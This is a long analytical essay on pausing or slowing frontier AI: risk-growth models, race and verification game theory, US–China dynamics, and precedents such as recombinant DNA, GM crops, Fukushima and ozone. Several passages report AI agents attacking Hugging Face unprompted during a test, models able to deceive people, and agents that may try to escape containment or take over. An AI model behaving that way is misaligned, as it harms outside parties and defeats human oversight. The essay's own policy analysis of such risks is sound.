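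Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue from this that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may well be high. Faster growth brings protective technologies sooner and makes people richer, and richer people will give up more for safety. Risk may then rise at first and later fall, as some kinds of pollution have in countries that grew rich. Faster growth gets a society through the period of high risk sooner, even if it makes each year of that period more dangerous.

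Trammell and Aschenbrenner mostly have state risk in mind. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, they explain that speed can still increase total risk if step risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. This could happen if companies ran several dangerous experiments at once, without learning from one before starting the next.

Suppose that in the example above, halving the speed of the advance also halves its total step risk. If the advance takes T months, the total risk is 0.5T + 120/T points. That is 16 points at full speed (12 months) and 17 at half speed (24 months), with a minimum of 15.5 points at about 15.5 months. A modest slowdown is therefore safer than full speed or half speed, even if nobody uses the extra time to learn anything.

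The argument about wealth also depends on a government spending the money on safety. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early version of the paper, objected that countries may build dangerous weapons for fear of their rivals, however rich they are. Harris (2023), in *Summary*, reports another objection to an early version, from the philosopher David Thorstad. That version tied risk to how much people consume, but Thorstad argued that the worst risks come from technology and that a rich society cannot remove those risks by consuming less.

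The conclusion is also about technology in general. In an earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) specified that they meant an acceleration across all sectors. A society that slowed only the most capable AI models, and let vaccines, ordinary software and safety research advance at full speed, would keep much of the protection that growth brings. So the argument, though strong against general stagnation, is much weaker against slowing only those models.

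### What does the extra time buy?

Amodei thinks extra time is far more useful now than it was in 2023. When people called for a pause that year, he saw little point in it because nobody could say what to do with the time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. He compares studying those models for safety to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models can do these things, so researchers can study how such behaviour arises and how to prevent it. Amodei believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

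This judgement comes from someone who sees unreleased models and also sells AI. It fits OpenAI's experience with its long-running model, when staff paused access and built safeguards that caught considerably more unwanted actions. But nobody knows how much such work reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, shows how much depends on that unknown. The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it beats top experts at almost all intellectual work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of control. The AI company in the model uses half of its computing power for making AI more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers.

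In the alternative, which Li Gan calls "learn-then-replay", the company stops making AI more capable for a year and uses all its computing power for safety research. It then develops AI at the original pace, a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so capability research takes only an eighth of it and the rest goes to safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers get nothing until month 30, so they lose all the value of AI services over the first two years and 13% of it over five years.

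These numbers are estimates rather than measurements. Li Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The group also judged that strict outside assessment of each company's risk could lower the 75% to about 40%. Li Gan treats this as equivalent to a year's pause, and calculates from it that a month of ordinary safety research would remove 8.3% of all later risk. The rest of the analysis depends on this figure for the productivity of safety research.

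| Productivity of safety research, compared with Li Gan's figure | What follows |
|---|---|
| Zero | Holding capability research to a small share of computing power raises the risk from 75% to about 80% |
| Below 57% | No policy can keep monthly risk under the chosen limit without delaying AI by more than a year |
| 69% | A year of learning first leaves a risk of 8% and costs 13% of five-year services |
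| 100% | Seven and a half months of learning first leaves a risk of 8% and costs 4.1% of five-year services |

In the first row, the company spends longer at each dangerous level and learns nothing, which is the state-risk problem again. The last two rows show that better evidence about productivity would be valuable, because a regulator who could rule out the lower figure could get the same safety at a third of the cost to customers.

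The 75% figure is also much higher than most estimates. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers have produced medians of 5% to 10%. If the risk starts at 10%, a policy can lower it by at most ten percentage points, while customers give up as much as before. Most people would still value a ten-point reduction highly, but the trade would be less one-sided.

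### When to pause

Bostrom would pause late, just before full deployment of a very capable system, whereas in Li Gan's main scenario it is better to pause at the start. A year-long pause at that point, with computing power moved from capability research to safety, cuts the risk from 75% to 15%, and no later start cuts it further. By about month 16 of the 18-month scenario, even a short pause does more harm than good, because the existing model is already dangerous and little development remains that a pause could make safer.

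If the productivity of safety research triples over the period and half of what researchers learn loses its value, the best time to start the pause moves to around month nine. Even then, waiting lowers the risk only slightly, from 30% with an immediate pause to 27%.

Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might think it pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. A temporary pause could become permanent, or governments could build oppressive controls to enforce it. Research might move to less careful countries or companies. If computer chips kept improving during the pause, AI might advance dangerously fast afterwards. Li Gan finds that this faster progress can help, because a company with more computing power passes through the most dangerous levels more quickly. A year's pause at the start then reduces the risk by almost five points,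 even if researchers learn nothing. But this assumes that step risk rises at most in proportion to speed, an assumption Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn about.

Much of the disagreement over timing is about how dangerous a very capable system is while its makers hold it back and study it. If they can keep it secure, the state risk of a late pause is low, and they can learn from the system that matters most. If they cannot, a late pause exposes people for months to the most dangerous system anyone has built. One recent failure favours pausing earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei cites this incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, and fears that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

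## What changes when rivals do not slow down?

Now suppose the society in the worked example has a rival developing the same technology. If the society waits, the rival adopts it irreversibly with probability q. The rival is less careful, so its version has a 0.4 chance of being harmful, and everyone shares the results. Over two periods, the rival's version has an expected value of 2 × (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30) = −12.

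Waiting is then worth 8(1 − q) − 12q, or 8 − 20q. Adopting now is still worth 4, as long as it stops the rival from adopting. The society should therefore wait only if q is below 0.2, which means that adopting now can be the better choice even when the rival will probably hold back.

### Would going first stop the rival?

This result depends on the rival being less careful. If the rival's AI had the same 0.2 chance of harm, it would be worth 4 to everyone, and waiting would be worth 8 − 4q, which is never less than 4. Apart from what the winner gains at the loser's expense, the society has a reason to hurry only if the rival's AI would be worse than its own.

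The result also assumes that adopting first keeps the rival from adopting. Let f be the chance that adopting first stops the rival, and suppose that otherwise everyone gets the rival's −12. Adopting now is then worth 4 − 16q(1 − f), and waiting is better whenever q is below 1/(1 + 4f). If going first has an even chance of stopping the rival, the threshold rises from 20% to 33%. If it has no chance, waiting is better unless the rival is certain to go ahead.

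Going first might even provoke the rival. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing makes a country's opponents more likely to race. Suppose the rival has a 30% chance of adopting if the society waits and a 60% chance if it doesn't, and that going first never stops the rival. Then waiting is worth 2 and adopting now is worth −5.6, so the society should wait. If going first were certain to stop the rival, the society should adopt at once, given the same 30% chance that the rival adopts if it waits.

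### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of a race to build AI. Each of n teams has an ability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At full enmity (e = 1), a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

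Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. A team that cuts safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e, so the expected gain is seε/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only adds danger, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain equals the loss at s = μ/(en), or the team chooses full safety if that figure is above 1.

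The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no abilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Disaster is more likely when more teams are competing and when they are more hostile to each other. It is also more likely when teams know how capable they and their rivals are, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take fewer safety precautions.

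That would be an argument for secrecy between AI companies, but the teams in this model choose only once, so none can respond to a rival's restraint. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. The further the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The firms race if the danger is low and hold back if it is high, purely to protect their own profits. At intermediate levels, either can happen. Secrecy makes restraint harder in their model because a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

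The firms in this model agree about how dangerous the technology is. Under deep uncertainty they may disagree, and one firm that thinks the danger is small could start a race. Distrust can also start a race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find that if each firm thinks its rival may well be the kind that never stops, both race until disaster strikes.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is even more pessimistic, finding that even an enormous danger may deter nobody. If the rival is about to deploy its AI anyway, and a disaster would hit both sides equally, a worse disaster makes deploying and waiting worse by the same amount, so only the prize for being first affects the choice. This differs from Fudenberg and Koh's result because a firm that stops in Tan's model cannot expect its rival to stop too. Tan models a race already under way, and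 contrasts it with a 2025 model in which players choose before the race begins and restraint can be stable. If both are right, rivals should try to reach an agreement early.

There is also a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players were more inclined to choose unsafe development when they were behind, so a country that extends its lead may make its rival more reckless.

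### One company or all of them

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Li Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition between companies matters, using the scenario from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* with three companies. If they all follow a common limit on research, chosen for their joint benefit, the research takes 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 4%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partway, and the risk falls much less.

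Li Gan attributes most of the difference to the contest for commercial leadership. But in the model, the strength of that contest is set to whatever level makes the companies choose the assumed speed. A contest that strong could explain such a race, but the result doesn't establish that real companies care that much about being first.

### How long could an agreement last?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Li Gan, 2026) extends the scenario to two countries, with the follower six months behind the leader. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from picking up the leader's methods and the rest from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to pick up, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. At constant speeds, catching up takes (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u times as long as the original lead, where u is the ratio of progress from the leader's methods to progress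 from the follower's own research when the leader stops. When u is 3.9, catching up takes twice as long as the original lead.

The table gives the modelled chance of catastrophe. Safety research continues during the pauses.

| What the countries do | If the first to finish ends the danger from both | If both carry on until they finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Only the leader pauses, for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
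| Both pause for 24 months and keep to it | 6.7% | 79% |

The middle column is Li Gan's main case, which assumes that whoever finishes first can somehow end the danger from the other country's AI. Without that assumption, even the two-year pause leaves a very high risk, mostly from the follower, whose safety research in the model is half as productive as the leader's. If it were equally productive, the 94% risk would fall to 62%. Sharing safety research with a rival could therefore reduce the risk a great deal.

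A country might also cheat by starting a secret programme during the pause. Li Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips and that their computing power doubles every six months. The visible gap between them stays the same, but the later the follower starts a secret programme, the more computing power it has for it. It needs 12 months to catch up if it starts at once, 8.6 months if it starts after a year and 5.7 months if it starts after two. The later the programme starts, the less time the leader has to discover it and respond.

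To find out when this would break the agreement, Li Gan gives each country the following values:

- 3.2 for cheating successfully
- 2.5 if both pause
- 1 if both race
- 0.6 for waiting while the other advances

If the leader discovers the cheating in time, it resumes development and both countries end up racing. Cheating is no better than complying if the chance of timely discovery is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1), or about 32%. Keeping the chance that high takes more inspection as the time available to discover cheating shrinks, and neither country will accept an inspection burden greater than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing. The burden reaches that limit when the follower needs only 6.9 months to catch up, about 19 months into the pause.

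The 6.7% figure is therefore for a 24-month pause, but in the same paper's main example the countries would stop paying for verification after 19 months. If inspection cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could never start. The agreement could last until month 25 if both countries also committed to equally good safety research. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could from the outset catch up in 4.4 months, and inspection would have to be cheaper for any agreement to work.

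Many of these inputs are judgments. The basic scenario, the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project. Li Gan assumed the rate of growth in computing power and the follower's weaker safety research, and chose the countries' values and the cost of inspection only for illustration. The inputs strongly affect the results. When Li Gan replaced the game's fairly mild risks with the scenario's own, racing was so dangerous that the leader could not credibly threaten to resume it until month six, and the agreement then held only until month ten.

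The claim that the response time shrinks is better supported than any of the dates, because it follows from the growth of computing power. If an agreement also stopped that growth, the response time would not shrink.

### China and the American lead

In January 2026, Amodei called it "fundamentally untenable" to stop AI or even slow it substantially. He wrote that the recipe for powerful AI was simple and that authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies held back. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum that month, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both said they would prefer a pause if every competitor joined, but Amodei thought such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

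By September Amodei was calling for a slowdown. He gave two reasons: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Both are reasons to think that continuing at full speed is more dangerous than it seemed in January, but neither suggests that China has become more willing to slow down.

Amodei still accepts a limit on slowing down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes his warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". It also reports a reply from David Sacks, a former Trump official who promoted the argument that slowing down lets adversaries catch up. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies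 they are supposed to restrain.

The dare is a reasonable test of sincerity, but a company could fail it and still be sincere. In Li Gan's model of competing companies, each has good reason to want a common limit but little reason to slow down alone.

Li Gan's two-country model gives some support to both Amodei and Sacks. The leader can pause for up to 12 months and still finish first, but a pause that long uses up the whole lead and leaves no time to respond to a surprise. Slowing down by capping monthly risk lowers the danger from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%, but raises the total danger from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up. If the leader instead gives 5% of its computing power to capability research and 25% to safety throughout, the total danger falls to 41%.

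How long the United States could slow down without losing its lead depends on how that lead is measured. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power. According to The Decoder, Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will have only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026. But Chinese models are close to the best American ones, which Anthropic blames partly on smuggled chips and on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres. If Anthropic is right, tighter controls could allow a longer pause. In Li Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower picks up the leader's methods extends the catch-up time from 12 months to about 15.

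Such controls may also make China less willing to sign an agreement. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises how American concern about the misuse of AI in general turned into concern about China and the "unspecified advantages" it might gain by being first. The criticism is fair, because we can't weigh the danger of coming second against the danger of racing without specifying what the country that came second would lose.

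Talks on AI between the United States and China are at an early stage. Berkowitz reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the two countries agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for serious incidents. Days later, President Trump turned down calls to cooperate with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Still, the US Treasury secretary said in November that the dialogue had begun (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

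### Does a pause store up a jump?

Bostrom warned that AI might advance dangerously fast after a pause if computing power kept growing during it. In Li Gan's scenario, computing power grows sixteenfold over a two-year pause. Research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so it quadruples. Development that would have taken 18 months then takes about six and a half, so the pause delays the final result by only about a year.

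The most dangerous stretch would then pass in about a third of the time, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants society to move slowly enough to notice its mistakes. In Li Gan's model, the risk still falls because researchers learn about safety during the pause. But if fast advances are more dangerous than Li Gan assumes, or if people can learn what they need only from the later systems, a long pause followed by rapid progress could be worse than steady progress.

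An agreement could reduce the problem by limiting how much computing power companies may use when they resume. That limit would be hard to maintain because the chips would already exist and each company would have a strong incentive to be the first to switch them on. The agreement could also slow the growth in chips, which would give inspectors more time to catch cheating. Or companies could slow down without stopping, as Amodei proposes.

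### The power to enforce a slowdown

Someone has to enforce any binding limit. Li Gan's second paper examines a proposal under which inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies could train advanced models only in audited facilities. An authority with these powers could largely decide who builds AI. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect today's leading companies and their profits.

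The race models do little to ease this worry, because they cover the chance of disaster but not who holds power afterwards. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk is lowest with only one team, and they suggest encouraging teams to merge. Li Gan's lower risk figures depend on the assumption that the first country to finish can end the danger from its rival's AI. A country able to do that could probably dominate its rival in other ways too.

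Supporters of slowing AI have to take this objection seriously because it relies on their own argument about irreversible steps. An agency or cartel that controlled the world's most powerful technology might be as hard to remove as a released model is to recall.

Advocates of slowing down can reply that racing also concentrates power. In Tan's model, the loser gets almost nothing, so whoever is fastest ends up in control. An agreement would at least preserve several rivals, each with a reason to watch the others. This is a good argument for a treaty between countries, but a weaker one for a licensing system run by a single government.

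It might also be possible to slow AI without a powerful enforcer. Li Gan finds that if every company published its research findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly, because none could get ahead. But publishing a method is one of the hardest steps to reverse, and foreign rivals could read it too.

Another safeguard is to make the powers expire unless legislatures or treaty members renew them. Short terms would also make cheating less attractive, because a secret programme could gain at most three months on a leader due to resume development in three months. But the largest reductions in Li Gan's model come from pauses of a year or more, so the parties would have to renew a short agreement several times, and any of them could leave at each renewal.

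## What happened when societies slowed other technologies?

Past slowdowns show what happened when societies restrained technologies simpler than AI, while models of rivalry suggest what might happen if some people slow down and others don't. For each slowdown, it helps to ask what people did not know, what they stopped, what they learned in the meantime, what they gave up by holding back, and whether they later lifted the restraint.

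### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biochemists learned to join DNA from different organisms. They grew this recombinant DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Nobody knew whether an altered strain might escape and spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They admitted they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that researchers might have to abandon some worthwhile work.

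Many scientists protested the moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Time's *Doomsday* mentions one precedent, from 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use. The appeal failed at first because a laboratory in Paris kept publishing.

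The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, and most agreed that the work should resume under strict precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, issued guidelines in June 1976 that matched the precautions to the suspected danger of each experiment. The safest experiments required only ordinary good practice, while the most dangerous required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

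The dangers of recombinant DNA research turned out to be minimal. Scientists seem to have learned this mostly after the halt, partly by working under the guidelines and partly by asking specialists in infection. Fredrickson regrets in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the biologists who wrote the rules had not consulted these specialists sooner, since the specialists understood how unlikely the laboratory strain was to start an epidemic. Some of the missing knowledge already existed in another profession, so the biologists could have learned it without waiting or using the technology.

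Loosening the rules took much longer than imposing them. Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time, thought they clearly needed revision within six months. But they included no procedure for changing them, and hearings, lawsuits and the threat of legislation kept them almost unchanged for thirty months. A new version, with such a procedure, took effect in January 1979. According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), the NIH relaxed the precautions in January 1980 for many experiments with the standard laboratory strain, which about 80% of studies used, and exempted work with that strain altogether in July 1981. Most of the field was therefore free of the rules seven years after the first halt.

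Nobody seems to have calculated how much was lost because of the halt. The loss was probably modest, because the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) recorded that the technique had no practical application yet. The first drug made with it, human insulin, reached American patients in 1982, and they already had insulin from animals. Fredrickson complained of "dangerous overreaction" in the politics that followed the halt, but still thought scientists facing an uncertain risk should begin with caution.

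### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops in 1998, without formally banning them. Critics feared that the new genes would spread to wild plants and that the crops would change farming in ways that harmed wildlife, either of which might be permanent.

Economists rarely apply the theory of irreversible choices to an actual pause, but Demont, Wesseler and Tollens (2003) did so for a sugar beet in *Biodiversity versus Transgenic Sugar Beet*. The beet survives certain weedkillers, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. Nobody could say how much permanent harm the beet might do, so Demont and his colleagues asked how much harm would be just enough to justify waiting.

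Let W be the yearly benefit to growers, which ends if they stop planting the beet. Let R be its permanent benefits, such as less damage from pesticides, and I its permanent harm. The hurdle h is the factor β/(β − 1) from the standard investment model. Europe should release the beet only if W is at least h × (I − R), so the most harm it should tolerate is

I* = R + W/h.

On average, W was €199 a hectare, R was €1.59 and h was 1.67, so I* was about €121 a hectare, or 69 cents a year for each EU household. If the EU is treated as a single decision-maker, good and bad years in different countries partly cancel out, which lowers h to 1.04 and raises I* to €1.10 per household. Demont and colleagues therefore put the threshold at roughly €1. The moratorium was right if the average household would value the permanent harm at more than that each year.

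Without any allowance for option value, h would be 1 and the limit about €1.15. The 1.67 hurdle lowers the limit to 69 cents, so allowing for option value changes the conclusion only if households value the harm at between 69 cents and €1.15. Above that range, ordinary cost-benefit analysis also supports the moratorium, and below it both methods support release.

Keeping the moratorium meant forgoing benefits of about €169 million a year, a figure also given in the journal version, *Biodiversity versus transgenic sugar beet* (2004). All of those benefits would have gone to growers, because EU policy fixed the price of sugar. Demont and colleagues doubted that people would accept the loss of biodiversity for less than €1 a year, which favours the moratorium. *Irreversible costs and benefits of transgenic crops* (2005) gives the same range of limits per hectare but says the environmental harm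 is unlikely to exceed them, which favours release. The calculation can't settle whether the harm would exceed those limits, which is the question the two sides have to argue about.

It also has an odd feature.

| | Yearly benefit per hectare (W) | Hurdle (h) | Most harm to tolerate per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | €179 | 1.25 | €145 |
| EU average | €199 | 1.67 | €121 |
| Finland | €251 | 3.69 | €69 |

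Demont and colleagues found that Finland would gain more than France from the beet but should tolerate less than half as much harm. This is because they estimated the hurdle from past swings in beet growers' profit margins, which were larger in Finland, and not from anything about Finnish wildlife. They treated the ecological harm as if it were known, so their result leaves out the value of learning how large it is, which was the main reason to wait.

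During the moratorium, people learned about herbicide-tolerant beet from small, controlled plantings while wider planting was on hold. In British trials that reported in 2003, researchers split about sixty beet fields in half and found fewer weeds, bees and butterflies in the halves with herbicide-tolerant beet. Europeans could also watch American farmers, who adopted the crop almost completely within about two years of its wide release in 2008.

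The EU resumed approving genetically modified crops in 2004, but mostly for import. A 2015 law let member countries ban cultivation, and more than half of them did. So for most European growers, a pause that governments could have lifted at any time became nearly permanent. Bostrom lists this outcome among the dangers of pausing AI.

### Nuclear power after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Within 14 months every other reactor in the country had stopped, because nobody was sure they could withstand a similar disaster.

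After the shutdown, power companies burned more fossil fuel to replace the lost power, and electricity prices rose. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, treated the price rise as a result of the shutdown and estimated how much the higher prices reduced electricity use. They then estimated how many more people died in very cold weather as a result, since people who use less electricity may heat their homes less.

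In a later research brief, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) compared these deaths with the accident's toll, which they put at an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. If their estimates hold nationwide, higher prices probably caused more deaths than that within four years. The abstract of their 2021 journal article omits this comparison.

The comparison doesn't show that the shutdown was a mistake. Closing the other reactors could only prevent further accidents, so the deaths it caused should be weighed against those from any further accidents it prevented, and nobody knows that number. About 90% of the accident's death toll also came from the evacuation, which was another precaution. The government's campaigns to save electricity may have led people to use less heating regardless of the price. On the other hand, the estimate covers only deaths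 from higher electricity prices and leaves out those from the air pollution caused by burning more fossil fuel.

Japan brought in stricter safety rules in 2013 and restarted the first reactor under them in August 2015, but many reactors never reopened. The study is good evidence that precaution can kill people, especially when it takes away something they already rely on. The closest parallel in AI would be an order to switch off systems that hospitals use every day. Delaying the training of the next model would be less similar, because nobody depends on that model yet.

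### The cost of acting late

In June 1974, a month before the letter about recombinant DNA, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. These gases were then common in spray cans and refrigerators, and nobody had yet measured any damage to the ozone layer from them. Some countries soon banned the gases in most spray cans, but governments did not agree on an international limit until 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

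The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second of two volumes on such hazards, includes a chapter on the costs of inaction. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013), which draw on that chapter, put the benefits of cutting ozone-depleting gases from 1987 at 20 million fewer skin cancers and 130 million fewer cataracts. The gases also warm the climate, and cutting them avoided the equivalent of 215 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over two decades, worth €2,150 billion at €10 a tonne.

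These figures compare acting in 1987 with not acting, so they don't measure the harm done by the 13-year wait. But the gases last for decades, and scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover only in the 2060s. Governments have tightened the limits since 1987. The delay was far longer for asbestos. A British factory inspector reported the harm from its dust in 1898, and Britain banned the last common form in 1999.

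In the summer of 1974, scientists warned that recombinant DNA experiments might be dangerous and that chlorofluorocarbons might damage the ozone layer. Nobody could have proved then which warning was right. Biologists paused the experiments at once, and it took about seven years to undo most of the restrictions that turned out to be excessive. The world was slow to act on chlorofluorocarbons, and the ozone layer will need most of a century to recover. These two cases fit the argument for caution very well, but a different pair might not.

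### How common are false alarms?

The European Environment Agency deliberately chose cases in which warnings came early and governments acted late, so the cases can't show how often early warnings are right. For its first volume, the agency invited industry to submit examples of needless precaution and received no suitable ones. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the second volume, reports their search for such examples.

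Researchers searched publications and websites, interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that had been described as needless regulation. Most came from a few critics of regulation, including Wildavsky. The researchers counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and scientists later had high confidence, meaning at least 67%, that the risk was not real. Four of the 88 cases qualified.

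| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| Scientists have not settled the matter | 32 | Genetically modified organisms |
| No government acted | 11 | Vaccines and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

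Of the four cases, only food irradiation involved holding back a technology for long. American regulators approved no new uses for about twenty years. Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, stayed on sale with a warning label. In the other two cases, officials did too much too soon. In 1971 they had farmers plant extra maize for fear of a crop disease, and in 1976 they tried to vaccinate the whole American population against swine flu.

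The swine flu campaign began after one soldier died and several others fell ill at an army base. President Ford treated rapid vaccination as the cautious choice, saying, "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution." About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. This would have kept the option of vaccinating open, although officials feared that distributing the vaccine would then take too long.

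Four out of 88 is a low rate, but it does not show that precaution is wrong only 5% of the time, because it counts unsettled cases against the critics, and some of those may turn out to be false alarms. Without those cases and the ones in which no government acted, the rate is four out of 45, or about 9%. The list also omits the rules on recombinant DNA research, which arguably fit the definition. It cannot include products that regulation prevented from being developed, since nobody knows what they would have been.

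Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but they conclude that fear of false alarms should not stop governments from taking warranted precautions. Their evidence shows that critics' best-known examples of false alarms are weaker than the critics believe, but it gives no reliable estimate of how often a new warning, such as one about AI, will prove false.

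### How AI differs

These cases are a small sample, and people chose most of them to make a point. They show that a voluntary halt is possible, that restraint can continue after the original reasons for it are gone, and that both haste and delay have killed people. They don't establish how likely slowing AI would be to turn out well. AI also differs from these technologies in ways that mostly make restraint harder.

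In the successful cases, only a few organisations had to agree, and they had little to lose. Most recombinant DNA laboratories relied on the same funder and had no products to sell. A few companies made most of the world's chlorofluorocarbons, and they could sell substitutes. Frontier AI also has only a few developers, but they have large revenues, close rivals, no common funder, and no obvious substitute to sell.

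AI models are also easier to copy than reactors because they can be downloaded. Illegal production of chlorofluorocarbons leaves traces in the air, which is how scientists discovered in 2018 that someone in eastern Asia had resumed making one of them. A stolen model leaves no such trace. Recombinant DNA is closer to AI, since scientists had published the methods and many laboratories could use them. The 1974 halt held anyway, but it only had to last seven months.

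AI may differ most from earlier technologies in how fast it changes. The recombinant DNA rules were out of date within six months and took thirty months to revise. In 14 months, AI went from failing almost all of FrontierMath's hardest problems to solving almost all of them. An AI rule that took thirty months to change could easily be too strict for old models and too weak for new ones at the same time.

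Containment worked well for recombinant DNA and let scientists learn while they continued their research. OpenAI's limited trial of its long-running model was a version of the same approach. Containment is attractive for AI but may be less reliable, because AI agents, unlike weakened bacteria, may actively try to escape. Some have already attacked outside systems during tests.

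## What would it mean to share the building of AI with society?

What people learn during a slowdown depends partly on who takes part. The biologists who wrote the first rules for recombinant DNA, for example, did not consult the infection specialists who could have told them how unlikely an epidemic was. If only a company's own engineers take part, a slower pace gives everyone else more time to watch but no more influence over the result.

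### Users, rules and machines

Historians and sociologists have found that people change a technology while it changes them, a process called co-construction. Schot (2001), in *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development*, gives the example of the telephone. Telephone companies sold it as a practical tool for businesses and households, and tried to discourage chatting, which they thought frivolous. Customers chatted anyway, and the companies eventually noticed that they could make money from it. Early car makers, who found no clear demand for cars, also learned from their buyers which features mattered.

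The same thing is happening with AI. Users complained about losing GPT-4o, and OpenAI brought it back. A government order led Anthropic to train a new filter for Claude Fable 5. The Polish doctors may have become worse at searching without AI after their hospitals introduced it.

In the first two cases, though, people outside the company influenced the product only after its release. Co-construction as a programme means giving people affected by a technology some influence earlier, while its makers can still change the design easily. This is one response to the Collingridge dilemma.

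### Bringing people into the design

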